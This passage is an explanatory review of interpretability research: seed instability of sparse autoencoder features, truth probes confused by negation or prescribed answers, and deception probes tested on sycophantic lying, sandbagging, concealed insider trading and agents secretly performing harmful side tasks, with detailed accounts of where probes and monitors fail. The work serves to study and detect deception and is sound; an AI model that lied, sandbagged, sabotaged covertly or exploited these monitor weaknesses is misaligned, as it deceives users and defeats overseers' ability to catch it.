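Both SAEs rebuild the point exactly, with two active features and the same activation strengths, so the training objective favours neither. Yet the closest pair of features between A and B is 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Someone who compared the features one by one would conclude that the SAEs had learned different things, although they had found the same plane.

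Gerasimov and colleagues call this basis ambiguity, and they looked for it in two ways. They first measured how many dimensions the decoder vectors of the unstable features occupy, using the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ q(j) log q(j))

The q(j) are the singular values of the matrix of decoder vectors, each divided by their sum. If the vectors spread equally over m perpendicular directions, the effective rank is m. The effective rank was 0.59 to 0.65 of the model's 768 dimensions for unstable features, and 0.80 to 0.81 for equally large sets of stable features.

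They then checked whether the subspace recurs. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of a second SAE nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. A linear classifier trained to pick out one SAE's unstable features by their decoder vectors worked about as well on another SAE.

The evidence for a shared region is good, but the region is large. An effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 corresponds to about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the variance of vectors spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, so some of the agreement between seeds is expected by chance.

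Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that the mechanism can work. They built a 32-dimensional dataset from 100 known features, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 confined to one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 almost every time, while features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. As a group, the SAE features for the plane still pointed into similar subspaces across seeds. The researchers say this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. A plane in 32 dimensions is also a much cleaner case than 500 dimensions out of 768.

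### Good explanations for networks that have learned nothing

A clear explanation may not be a sign that a feature would recur. Heap et al. warn that even random networks can yield plausible explanations, based on their experiments on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model and on copies with random weights, then sampled 100 features per SAE and scored automatic explanations of them. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector.

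In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Trained and random scores differed more in the smallest models. Heap et al. also measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of trained models, but not in random models.

One explanation is that the activations of a network with random weights still carry information about the input word. An SAE can then learn a feature that fires on one word, and "fires on the word 'lock'" accurately describes such a feature.

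Heap et al. did not compare features across seeds in their main experiments, but Gerasimov and colleagues made that comparison for a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of its features were stable across seeds, yet explanations of its features could still score highly. A feature's explanation can therefore score highly even if no other seed would produce that feature.

Within a trained model, explanations carry some information about whether features recur. Stable features were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have an explanation with a perfect score. OpenAI's GPT-5, shown only the text of the explanations, sorted features into the two groups with 88% accuracy on 100 test cases (interval 80% to 93%). The main clue was whether the explanation described spelling or meaning, which scores don't measure.

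### Penalising large weights

Researchers have tried several ways of making features recur. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tests the simplest, which is to add a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia 70M, the share of live features that passed the strict matching rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty also collapsed about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features in the version tested most closely. So although the share of reproducible features rose from 2% to 35%, their number rose only from about 330 to about 600. The authors suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn similar features, but they leave that comparison to future work.

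They also tested steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations as it generates text, to push the text towards what the feature represents. They sampled 300 features from each SAE and tried each on three prompts. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it, but the second figure excludes 115 features for which the automatic method produced no valid explanation. Counting those as failures gives 8.0%, which is not a significant improvement at this sample size.

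### Pooling features from several SAEs

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Its average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but its scores fell slightly on two tests of how precisely researchers can remove a chosen concept.

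The method's main drawback is the compute it needs, although pooling only four SAEs was enough to fill most of the new dictionary with features that recur often. Its stability also comes partly from leaving out features that rarely recur. Some of the chosen features drifted towards lower reappearance probabilities during the final training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

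Another approach, giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little, also reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

### Tying features to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where features can point. An ordinary SAE can place a decoder vector anywhere in the space. An archetypal SAE builds each one as a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Because there are too many activations to average over, Fel and colleagues grouped them into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres. A relaxed version also allows a small deviation:

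D = WC + Λ

C holds the cluster centres, W the weights and Λ the deviation, whose size has a fixed limit.

On DINOv2, a vision model, the average cosine similarity between matched features from different seeds rose from 0.542 for a TopK SAE to 0.927 for the relaxed version. Explained variance barely changed (89.5% and 89.3%), so at first sight the relaxed version has almost no drawback.

Two details make the gain hard to judge. The features within an archetypal dictionary resemble one another much more than those in a TopK dictionary. The stable rank, a rough count of the directions that dominate a dictionary, was 5.9 for the archetypal dictionary and 141.6 for the TopK one. If all the features point in similar directions, even poorly matched pairs from two seeds will have a high cosine similarity. The published pseudocode also gives W and Λ the same starting values in every run, so SAEs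 that use the same cluster centres start from the same dictionary. That could inflate the match between seeds, as it may have done for Gemma Scope.

The result may also not extend to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text and couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

### Consistency as a goal of training

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should report feature consistency alongside reconstruction error and choose SAE designs partly for consistency. If features recur, researchers can reuse explanations across SAEs, and other teams can replicate their findings. People who receive features from an SAE trained on private data would also have some reason to trust those features.

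Song and colleagues measure consistency as the average cosine similarity of matched features, ignoring sign. TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M reached 0.80, and they conclude that high consistency is achievable. That figure doesn't mean that 80% of features recur, and they chose the settings of each SAE type to maximize it. Similarity averaged 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common, so the overall average hides the same weakness on rare features that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

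The theoretical argument uses a result from sparse coding. Suppose that two SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active features, and that within each dictionary no two different sets of k activations give the same output. If the data are varied enough, the two dictionaries must be identical except for the order and scale of their features.

These conditions are demanding. The theorem guarantees a unique answer for a suitable dataset of k × C(n, k)² examples, where n is the number of features and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16,384 features with 64 active, that is more than 10^360 examples, though far fewer may be enough in practice. The condition on the dictionaries also fails if three features lie in one plane, because each is then a combination of the other two. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the case where Gerasimov and colleagues deliberately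 produced unstable features.

Song and colleagues' simulations show that dictionary size also affects consistency across seeds. TopK SAEs with exactly as many features as the artificial data recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97. With twice as many, they still recovered the true features well (0.95), but different seeds agreed less (0.77). Nobody knows the right number of features for a real language model, and low consistency doesn't prove that the features found are wrong.

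The studies also disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK above the older ReLU type, while Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, find the reverse. They used different measures and tuned their SAEs differently, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

Consistency is worth reporting but would be risky as the only target, because a design that forces every run towards the same dictionary would score perfectly whether or not the model uses those features.

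### Steering, search, detection and complete lists

Song and colleagues say that instability severely compromises applications such as steering, because these applications assume that features are well defined. This seems too strong for work with a single SAE, where adding or suppressing a feature has a real effect even if no other seed would produce that feature. The objection does hold for transfer, since a result or an explanation may not carry over to a retrained SAE.

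Search and detection can still work when features do not recur, for the same reason. A researcher who uses a feature to find unusual passages can read them, and a feature used as a detector can be scored on labelled examples. In the plane example, the feature nearest to a concept at 30° is 30° away in both SAEs, but in each a weighted sum of two features points exactly at the concept. A different seed may therefore change which features a detector needs without removing the information. These arguments rest on how the tools work. Repeating the same steering or detection task with SAEs from many seeds would test them directly.

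Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activation space, not an exhaustive list of the features a model uses. The subspaces that recur across seeds can't serve as that list either, because finding a 500-dimensional region doesn't identify the concepts in it.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAE features are not basic units. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues showed that features change with the size of the dictionary and that features from different dictionaries can be merged. So even if training made SAEs of the same size agree on every feature across seeds, a larger SAE could still divide the same activations differently.

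## Truth probes trained on small sets of simple statements

Unlike an SAE, a linear probe hardly depends on its seed, so the choice of training examples matters far more. This is clearest in truth probes. Researchers train them to tell true statements from false ones, hoping to detect when a language model writes something it internally represents as false. The training sets are usually short sentences from a few templates.

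### Building a probe from cities and translations

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used sentences such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". Marks and Tegmark took cities with more than 500,000 people and wrote one true and one false statement about each. They drew the countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, because otherwise a probe could learn that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true. A second set of 354 statements gave English meanings for Spanish words, half of them wrong. They also negated the statements in both sets with the word "not".

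To train a probe, they followed these steps:

1. Run the model on each statement and record the residual stream at the full stop, in a middle layer. Patching experiments had shown that activations there influence whether the model calls the statement true or false.
2. Subtract the average activation of the dataset.
3. Find a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones, either by logistic regression or by subtracting the average false activation from the average true one.
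4. Score a new statement by how far its activation lies along that direction.

They trained each probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%, then on every other dataset. Repeating this for each training set fills a transfer matrix, with one row for each training set and one column for each test set. The diagonal shows whether a probe works on new statements of the kind it trained on, and the other cells show whether the same direction works on different kinds. If the scores are AUROCs, a value near 0 means the direction separates true from false statements almost perfectly but in reverse.

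Good transfer can rule out many shortcuts, but not a property that correlates with truth in both datasets. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", together with their "smaller than" counterparts, correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish translations, which no fact about numbers could explain.

### The word "not"

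Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an influential early truth probe. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), it was a small neural network trained on a language model's activations for true and false statements about various topics. It classified statements accurately, but all its training statements were affirmative. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed that this probe and another type, which needs no truth labels, failed to generalise in basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on statements containing "not". According to a shorter post, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the tests used a single model, LLaMA 30B.

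Marks and Tegmark suggested that a probe might learn "close association" instead of truth. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so an affirmative sentence that links them is probably true, and one that contains "not" is probably false. The probability the model assigns to the text, a related property, follows the same pattern. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for the cities and 0.95 for the translations. For the negated versions, it was −0.63 and −0.89.

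To check whether their probes were only detecting probability, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on ordinary text that ended in a likely or unlikely word. These probes did well on the translations but worse than chance on some datasets where probable statements tend to be false. The probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better, so they must have detected something more than probability.

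### Two directions that affirmative statements can't separate

Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation of the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

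| Statement | τ | p | Activation minus the average | Along t_G | Along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'" | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P | + | + |
| "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P | − | − |
| "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P | + | − |
| "The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean 'one'" | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P | − | + |

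The last two columns agree in the two affirmative rows. If the training set contains only such rows, probes that read t_G, t_P or a mixture of both fit it equally well. The negated rows distinguish these probes.

The equation also shows what happens to a probe that subtracts the average false activation from the average true one. Trained on affirmative statements, it gets the direction 2(t_G + t_P). Its score for a true negated statement is then

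2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe can't tell true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, it scores the false ones above the true ones. Training on more affirmative statements doesn't fix this, because it reduces the noise in the estimate of t_G + t_P but gives no information about how much each direction contributes to the sum.

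Adding a few negated statements to the training set reduces the unwanted t_P part of the probe's direction. If a share q of the set is negated, with equal numbers of true and false statements of each kind, the direction becomes 2(t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P), so the t_P part disappears at q = 0.5. If t_G and t_P are equally long and at right angles, true negated statements get positive scores even at q = 0.1. Those scores are only a ninth as large as the scores of true affirmative statements, so noise in the activations could still cause many errors.

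Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions to Meta's Llama 3 8B, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as expected from the table. They found a similar pattern in five other models. They caution that other kinds of statement could reveal that truth takes up more than two dimensions.

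Truth can also be confused with features specific to one topic. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They therefore balanced their training sets across topics.

### More kinds of statement

The same study shows that a probe with stable accuracy on data like its training set can be less accurate and less stable on other data. Logistic regression reached 94.6% accuracy on topics left out of training, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points over 20 random draws of the training statements. On lies that the model told in role-play scenarios, its accuracy was 79%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A method that uses t_G and a separate correction for polarity kept about 94% in both tests. Redrawing statements from the same datasets would not have revealed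 this difference.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared variety with quantity more directly in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA examples but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained a probe on over 40 datasets covering many tasks, such as answering questions and turning tables into text. It was about 70% accurate on kinds of task absent from its training data, 14 points above a probe trained on one dataset.

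About ten examples per dataset, or roughly 400 in total, were enough for high performance, and going beyond 800 per dataset brought no significant gain. This is what one would expect if the main problem is too few kinds of data, much as adding names to a fixed set of templates hardly raises the effective sample size. Still, 70% is a modest score, since asking the model whether an answer was correct gave about 63% on the same eight datasets.

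Varied training statements help only if they separate things the probe would otherwise confuse. Bürger and colleagues found that adding negated statements also helped separate true from false compound statements joined by "and" or "or". Adding compound statements as well brought only a marginal further improvement.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, provide the most informative recent transfer matrix. They trained probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with five types of statement:

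- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

Each of the first four types has about 1,200 statements, written by another language model and filtered by hand. The ethical type uses 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset.

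They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, recorded its answers, then asked again with a fictional expert stating a preferred answer. If the model gave up its original answer to agree with the expert, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the honest control cases, the expert preferred the model's original answer, so the model agrees with the expert in both groups and a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

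In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label a true statement as the lie. The table gives AUROCs for part of the matrix.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | New examples from the same dataset | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
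| Any of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | about 0.28 |

If the researchers had tested only the five truth types, the matrix would have looked like strong evidence for a general truth detector. All five involve plain statements whose truth doesn't depend on what the user wants, so in that respect they are less varied than their names suggest.

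The expectation-inverted results depend partly on what counts as a lie. A probe that detects literal truth should score near 0 on this dataset because the labels are reversed, and one that detects whether the model defies expectations should score near 1. The AUROC of 0.55 is not close to either value. The 0.28 in the other direction is easier to interpret, since a probe trained on reversed labels should tend to rank ordinary statements in reverse.

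A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists, even though training on one dataset doesn't find it, and that it coexists with directions that work for only one or a few kinds of truth. To support the claim about these narrower directions, they removed the directions that predict one type of truth from the activations and retrained the probes. The new probes still worked on their own type but failed on some of the others.

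The joint probe's success is weaker evidence that it would work in new situations, because Ying and colleagues tested it on new examples from its training datasets, not on a kind of lie missing from them. They recommend training on the most varied data possible, but warn that a new type of deception could evade even a broadly trained probe.

They also found a measure that predicts almost exactly which transfers succeed. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

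(w_A · Σw_B) / (√(w_A · Σw_A) × √(w_B · Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is a cosine similarity that gives little weight to directions in which the activations barely vary. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It helps to explain the matrix but is less useful as a forecast, because calculating w_B takes labelled examples from the test dataset, and anyone who has those can test probe A on them directly.

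The matrix also changes when the model receives further training. Probes trained on simple statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed the same drop only when the probe's training penalised large weights more heavily, so part of the effect depends on how researchers train the probe.

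### When truth and the expected answer are the same

Training only on honest behaviour creates the same ambiguity as training only on affirmative statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite bit. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't rely on the letter alone.

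On every ally trial, the true bit is the answer the game prescribes, so a probe trained on these trials to read the truth is identical to one trained to read the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The four-case table applies here too, with allies replacing affirmative statements and rivals replacing negated ones.

On rival trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are opposites. Swapping the labels turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so the probe's AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer must add up to 1. If it scores 0.006 as a truth detector, it scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A reader who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

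Jayabahu compared probes trained on ally trials alone with probes trained on both roles, using the last layer's activations. The last two columns show how well each probe identified the true bit on new rival trials.

| Model | Lies to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three seeds) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
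| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, always gives rivals the same bit | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward, always gives rivals the same bit | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The final column shows that the true bit was still readable in every case. The last two rows show that a probe can succeed on rival trials despite aliasing, but testing it on more ally trials can't determine whether it will.

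Jayabahu gave one model 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one version, a probe trained on that version's ally trials and a probe carried over from another version both classified new ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. But carried-over probes can also do badly. A probe trained on prompts that state the bit had an AUROC as low as 0.282 in a version of the game where the model has to work the bit out.

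There are two reasons to be cautious about the perfect scores in the last column of the table. The probes trained on both roles had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not compare the methods at equal size, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may read a copy of it that the model never uses. In the version where the model had to work out the bit, a probe trained on both roles reached 1.000 only in the deeper layers of one model. Copying is a less likely explanation for that result, but no model in that version lied reliably.

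### Choosing the next kind of example

When adding data, it helps to check which other features match truth on every training example. Candidates include word association in affirmative statements, the prescribed answer in obedient behaviour, and the beliefs that go with a role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character prompt. This comparison is stricter because the prompt can't reveal which answers are false. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth varies independently of such features.

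Researchers can do this only for alternatives they have thought of and can label. Negated statements are easy to write, but Jayabahu's game requires rival trials with known answers, and someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no such examples.

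## Deception probes moved to new situations

A deception probe is meant to detect when a model is trying to mislead someone, whereas a truth probe is meant to detect false statements. Developers would like to use deception probes on models that nobody has yet caught deceiving anyone, so they have to train the probes on easy examples and hope that the probes transfer.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) made this look feasible in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe:

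1. Take a short factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the residual stream at every token of the answer except the last five.
4. Train a logistic regression to tell which instruction came before the answer.

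The two answers are identical, so the probe can't learn the label from their wording. Leaving out the last five tokens cuts the sentence off before "largest" or "smallest" appears, which should stop the probe from detecting only whether the statement is true.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then applied the probe to Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios such as concealing insider trading, deliberately underperforming on a test (sandbagging) and role-play. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers considered this promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

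### Counting responses and counting scenarios

The AUROC for one scenario compares individual deceptive responses with individual honest ones. An AUROC of 0.96 from 100 responses of each kind has a standard error of about 0.014, which would fall to about 0.005 with 1,000 of each. But all of these responses come from the same scenario, so the extra precision applies only there. Anyone deploying the probe needs to know whether it will work in untested scenarios, and for that claim the unit of replication is the scenario.

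Natarajan and colleagues applied a probe with the same default instructions to ten deception datasets in Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google. The average AUROC was 0.689, with a standard deviation of 0.165 across datasets. If the ten datasets were a random sample, the 95% interval for the average over all such datasets would run from about 0.57 to 0.81. For a single new dataset, the range is

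0.689 ± 2.26 × 0.165 × √(1 + 1/10)

or from 0.30 to the maximum of 1. The probe could be perfect in the next scenario or rank most honest responses as more deceptive than the lies.

Even ten overstates the number of independent datasets, because five come from one benchmark, MASK, which puts models under pressure to lie. Others come from *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), which covers several kinds of lie. According to von Klinski and colleagues, *Liars' Bench* also found that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes can fail to generalise.

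### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes with different instructions, factual statements, layers and tokens to find out what determines how well they work. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were similar (71.0% and 4.5%). Adding more facts to the training set is therefore unlikely to help much.

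They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment and invented evidence. The table compares the default instructions with whichever of the 16 worked best on each dataset.

| Dataset | Default instructions | Best of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading a user of a false fact | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
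| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lying about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Natarajan and colleagues' default probe performs close to chance on sandbagging, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported an AUROC above 0.96. The two teams used different models, and Natarajan and colleagues repeated only the variance analysis on the larger one, so it isn't clear whether the difference comes from the model or from something else in the setup.

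The scores in the last column are optimistic because the researchers picked the best probe using the same data on which they scored it. They also tried choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and ranking all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes on a given dataset are partly real. On artificial data, the probe for a given kind of deception beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. A single pair of instructions, chosen for its average performance, reached only 0.721 on the ten datasets.

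Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train probes for those. This is sensible for a known threat but less helpful when a developer doesn't know how a model might deceive, which is when a general detector is attractive.

### Lies with and without an instruction

Deception probes are usually trained on deception that the prompt requests, but a monitor mostly has to catch deception that nobody requested. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested transfer in both directions between instructed and spontaneous deception on Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed setting, the prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction, and another language model judged whether the answer was deceptive. Balanced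 accuracy is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive responses.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Probes transfer worse from instructed to spontaneous deception, the direction that matters for monitoring, than the other way around. Part of the gap arises because spontaneous deception is harder to detect, even for a probe trained on it. The transferred probe keeps 98% or 96% of the balanced accuracy of a probe trained in the test setting, depending on the direction.

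The asymmetry is much clearer for probes that also classify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but over 99% of honest responses. A probe trained on spontaneous examples correctly labelled at least 92% of each type of deception in the instructed setting.

The study covers one model, and another language model wrote the scenarios. Luikham repeated the probe experiments with three seeds, and the results varied by only about 0.02. They are therefore stable for these scenarios, but new scenarios could still change them. The automatic judge agreed with a human on only 82% to 85% of a sample of 120 responses, so some of the spontaneous labels are probably wrong.

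### Characters with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues' test on characters such as a flat-earther shows that several earlier probes detect the character prompt rather than deception. In the easier version, only the false answers follow a character prompt, so a probe can pick them out by detecting the prompt. The stricter version removes this cue by putting a character prompt before the true answers too.

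In a separate compliance test, the true answers break an instruction and the false answers follow it. For instance, the system prompt requires a number in square brackets and the user asks for 7 + 6. The true answer is "(13)" and the false one is "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means the probe ranks every true answer as more honest than every false one.

| Probe | Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
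|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | Stories with a motive to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cundy and Gleave | About 130,000 truthful and dishonest answers, paired by prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | Simple facts, negations, and questions whose prompt demands the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

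The low compliance scores suggest that many probes classify answers that break an instruction as lies. The standard training set could cause this. Von Klinski and colleagues describe its statements as true facts, so every "deceptive" example would disobey an instruction to be dishonest, while every "honest" example would follow its instruction.

Natarajan and colleagues found a case that fits this explanation. They told a model to protect Boeing's reputation and asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies classified it correctly.

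The new probe's perfect compliance score is unsurprising because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to separate truth from compliance. Its results on the characters are better evidence, with an average AUROC of at least 0.90 on all three models under both prompt conditions. But some characters remain difficult, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter stories, for whom its AUROC on Gemma 3 27B was 0.693 in the stricter version.

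Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on the compliance test and two similar tests, but 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a contradiction of what the model says in its default role, because false information can harm users whatever the model's reason for giving it. One can object that an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying. A company that doesn't want alarms about harmless fiction would need a different definition, and some of these failures would then be correct behaviour. Two teams can therefore agree on all of a probe's scores and still disagree about whether it works.

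### A much larger training set

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reply to this pessimism, suggesting that earlier probes failed because they were too simple and trained on too little data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each covering a different topic or format. They trained the probes to detect statements the model believes are false, a narrower target than deception. Most examples contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so researchers can label them without knowing what a particular model believes.

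About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. With the question "Did you answer accurately?", there are four cases:

| First answer | Reply to the question | Is the reply false? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | No |
| Honest | "No" | Yes |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | Yes |
| Deceptive | "No" | No |

Neither the first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label on its own. The design serves the same purpose for follow-up questions as negated statements do for truth probes.

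Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and computer tasks. In half the episodes, the system prompt also told the agent to secretly carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and subtracted the probe's score for "Yes" from its score for "No".

The strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's visible actions. On BashArena, a similar benchmark for agents that administer computer systems, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, a small gap can correspond to a larger one at a particular threshold. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected sabotage steps at a rate 25 to 28 percentage points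 higher than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model.

#### Size, variety and capacity

To measure the effect of training set size, the researchers trained probes on between 3,000 and 153,000 transcripts and tested them on the three largest agents. Performance was still improving at 153,000. Every smaller set drew equally from all 28 families, so the curve measures the gain from size with variety held constant. Measuring the gain from variety requires training on a fixed number of transcripts from fewer or more families, which the paper treats separately from its headline results. A developer can't tell from the size curve alone whether to collect more examples of known lies or look for new kinds.

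The benefit of more complex probes depended on the model. On Kimi K3, linear probes scored 0.89, and two types that combine information from many tokens and layers scored 0.98. On the other large models, all four types of probe scored within 0.05 of each other.

#### What the tests cover

The evidence for transfer is better here than in the earlier studies, because the training transcripts barely resemble an agent at work. But the researchers used 14 of SHADE-Arena's 26 scenarios. They excluded 11 by hand because individual steps were hard to label as sabotage, and one because its side task was not a discrete action. The confidence intervals come from resampling episodes, not scenarios. If a probe worked in all 14 scenarios and they were a random sample, the lower bound on how often it works in such scenarios would be 81%. BashArena has 628 main tasks but only four side tasks, so it provides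 far more evidence about harmless work than about different kinds of sabotage.

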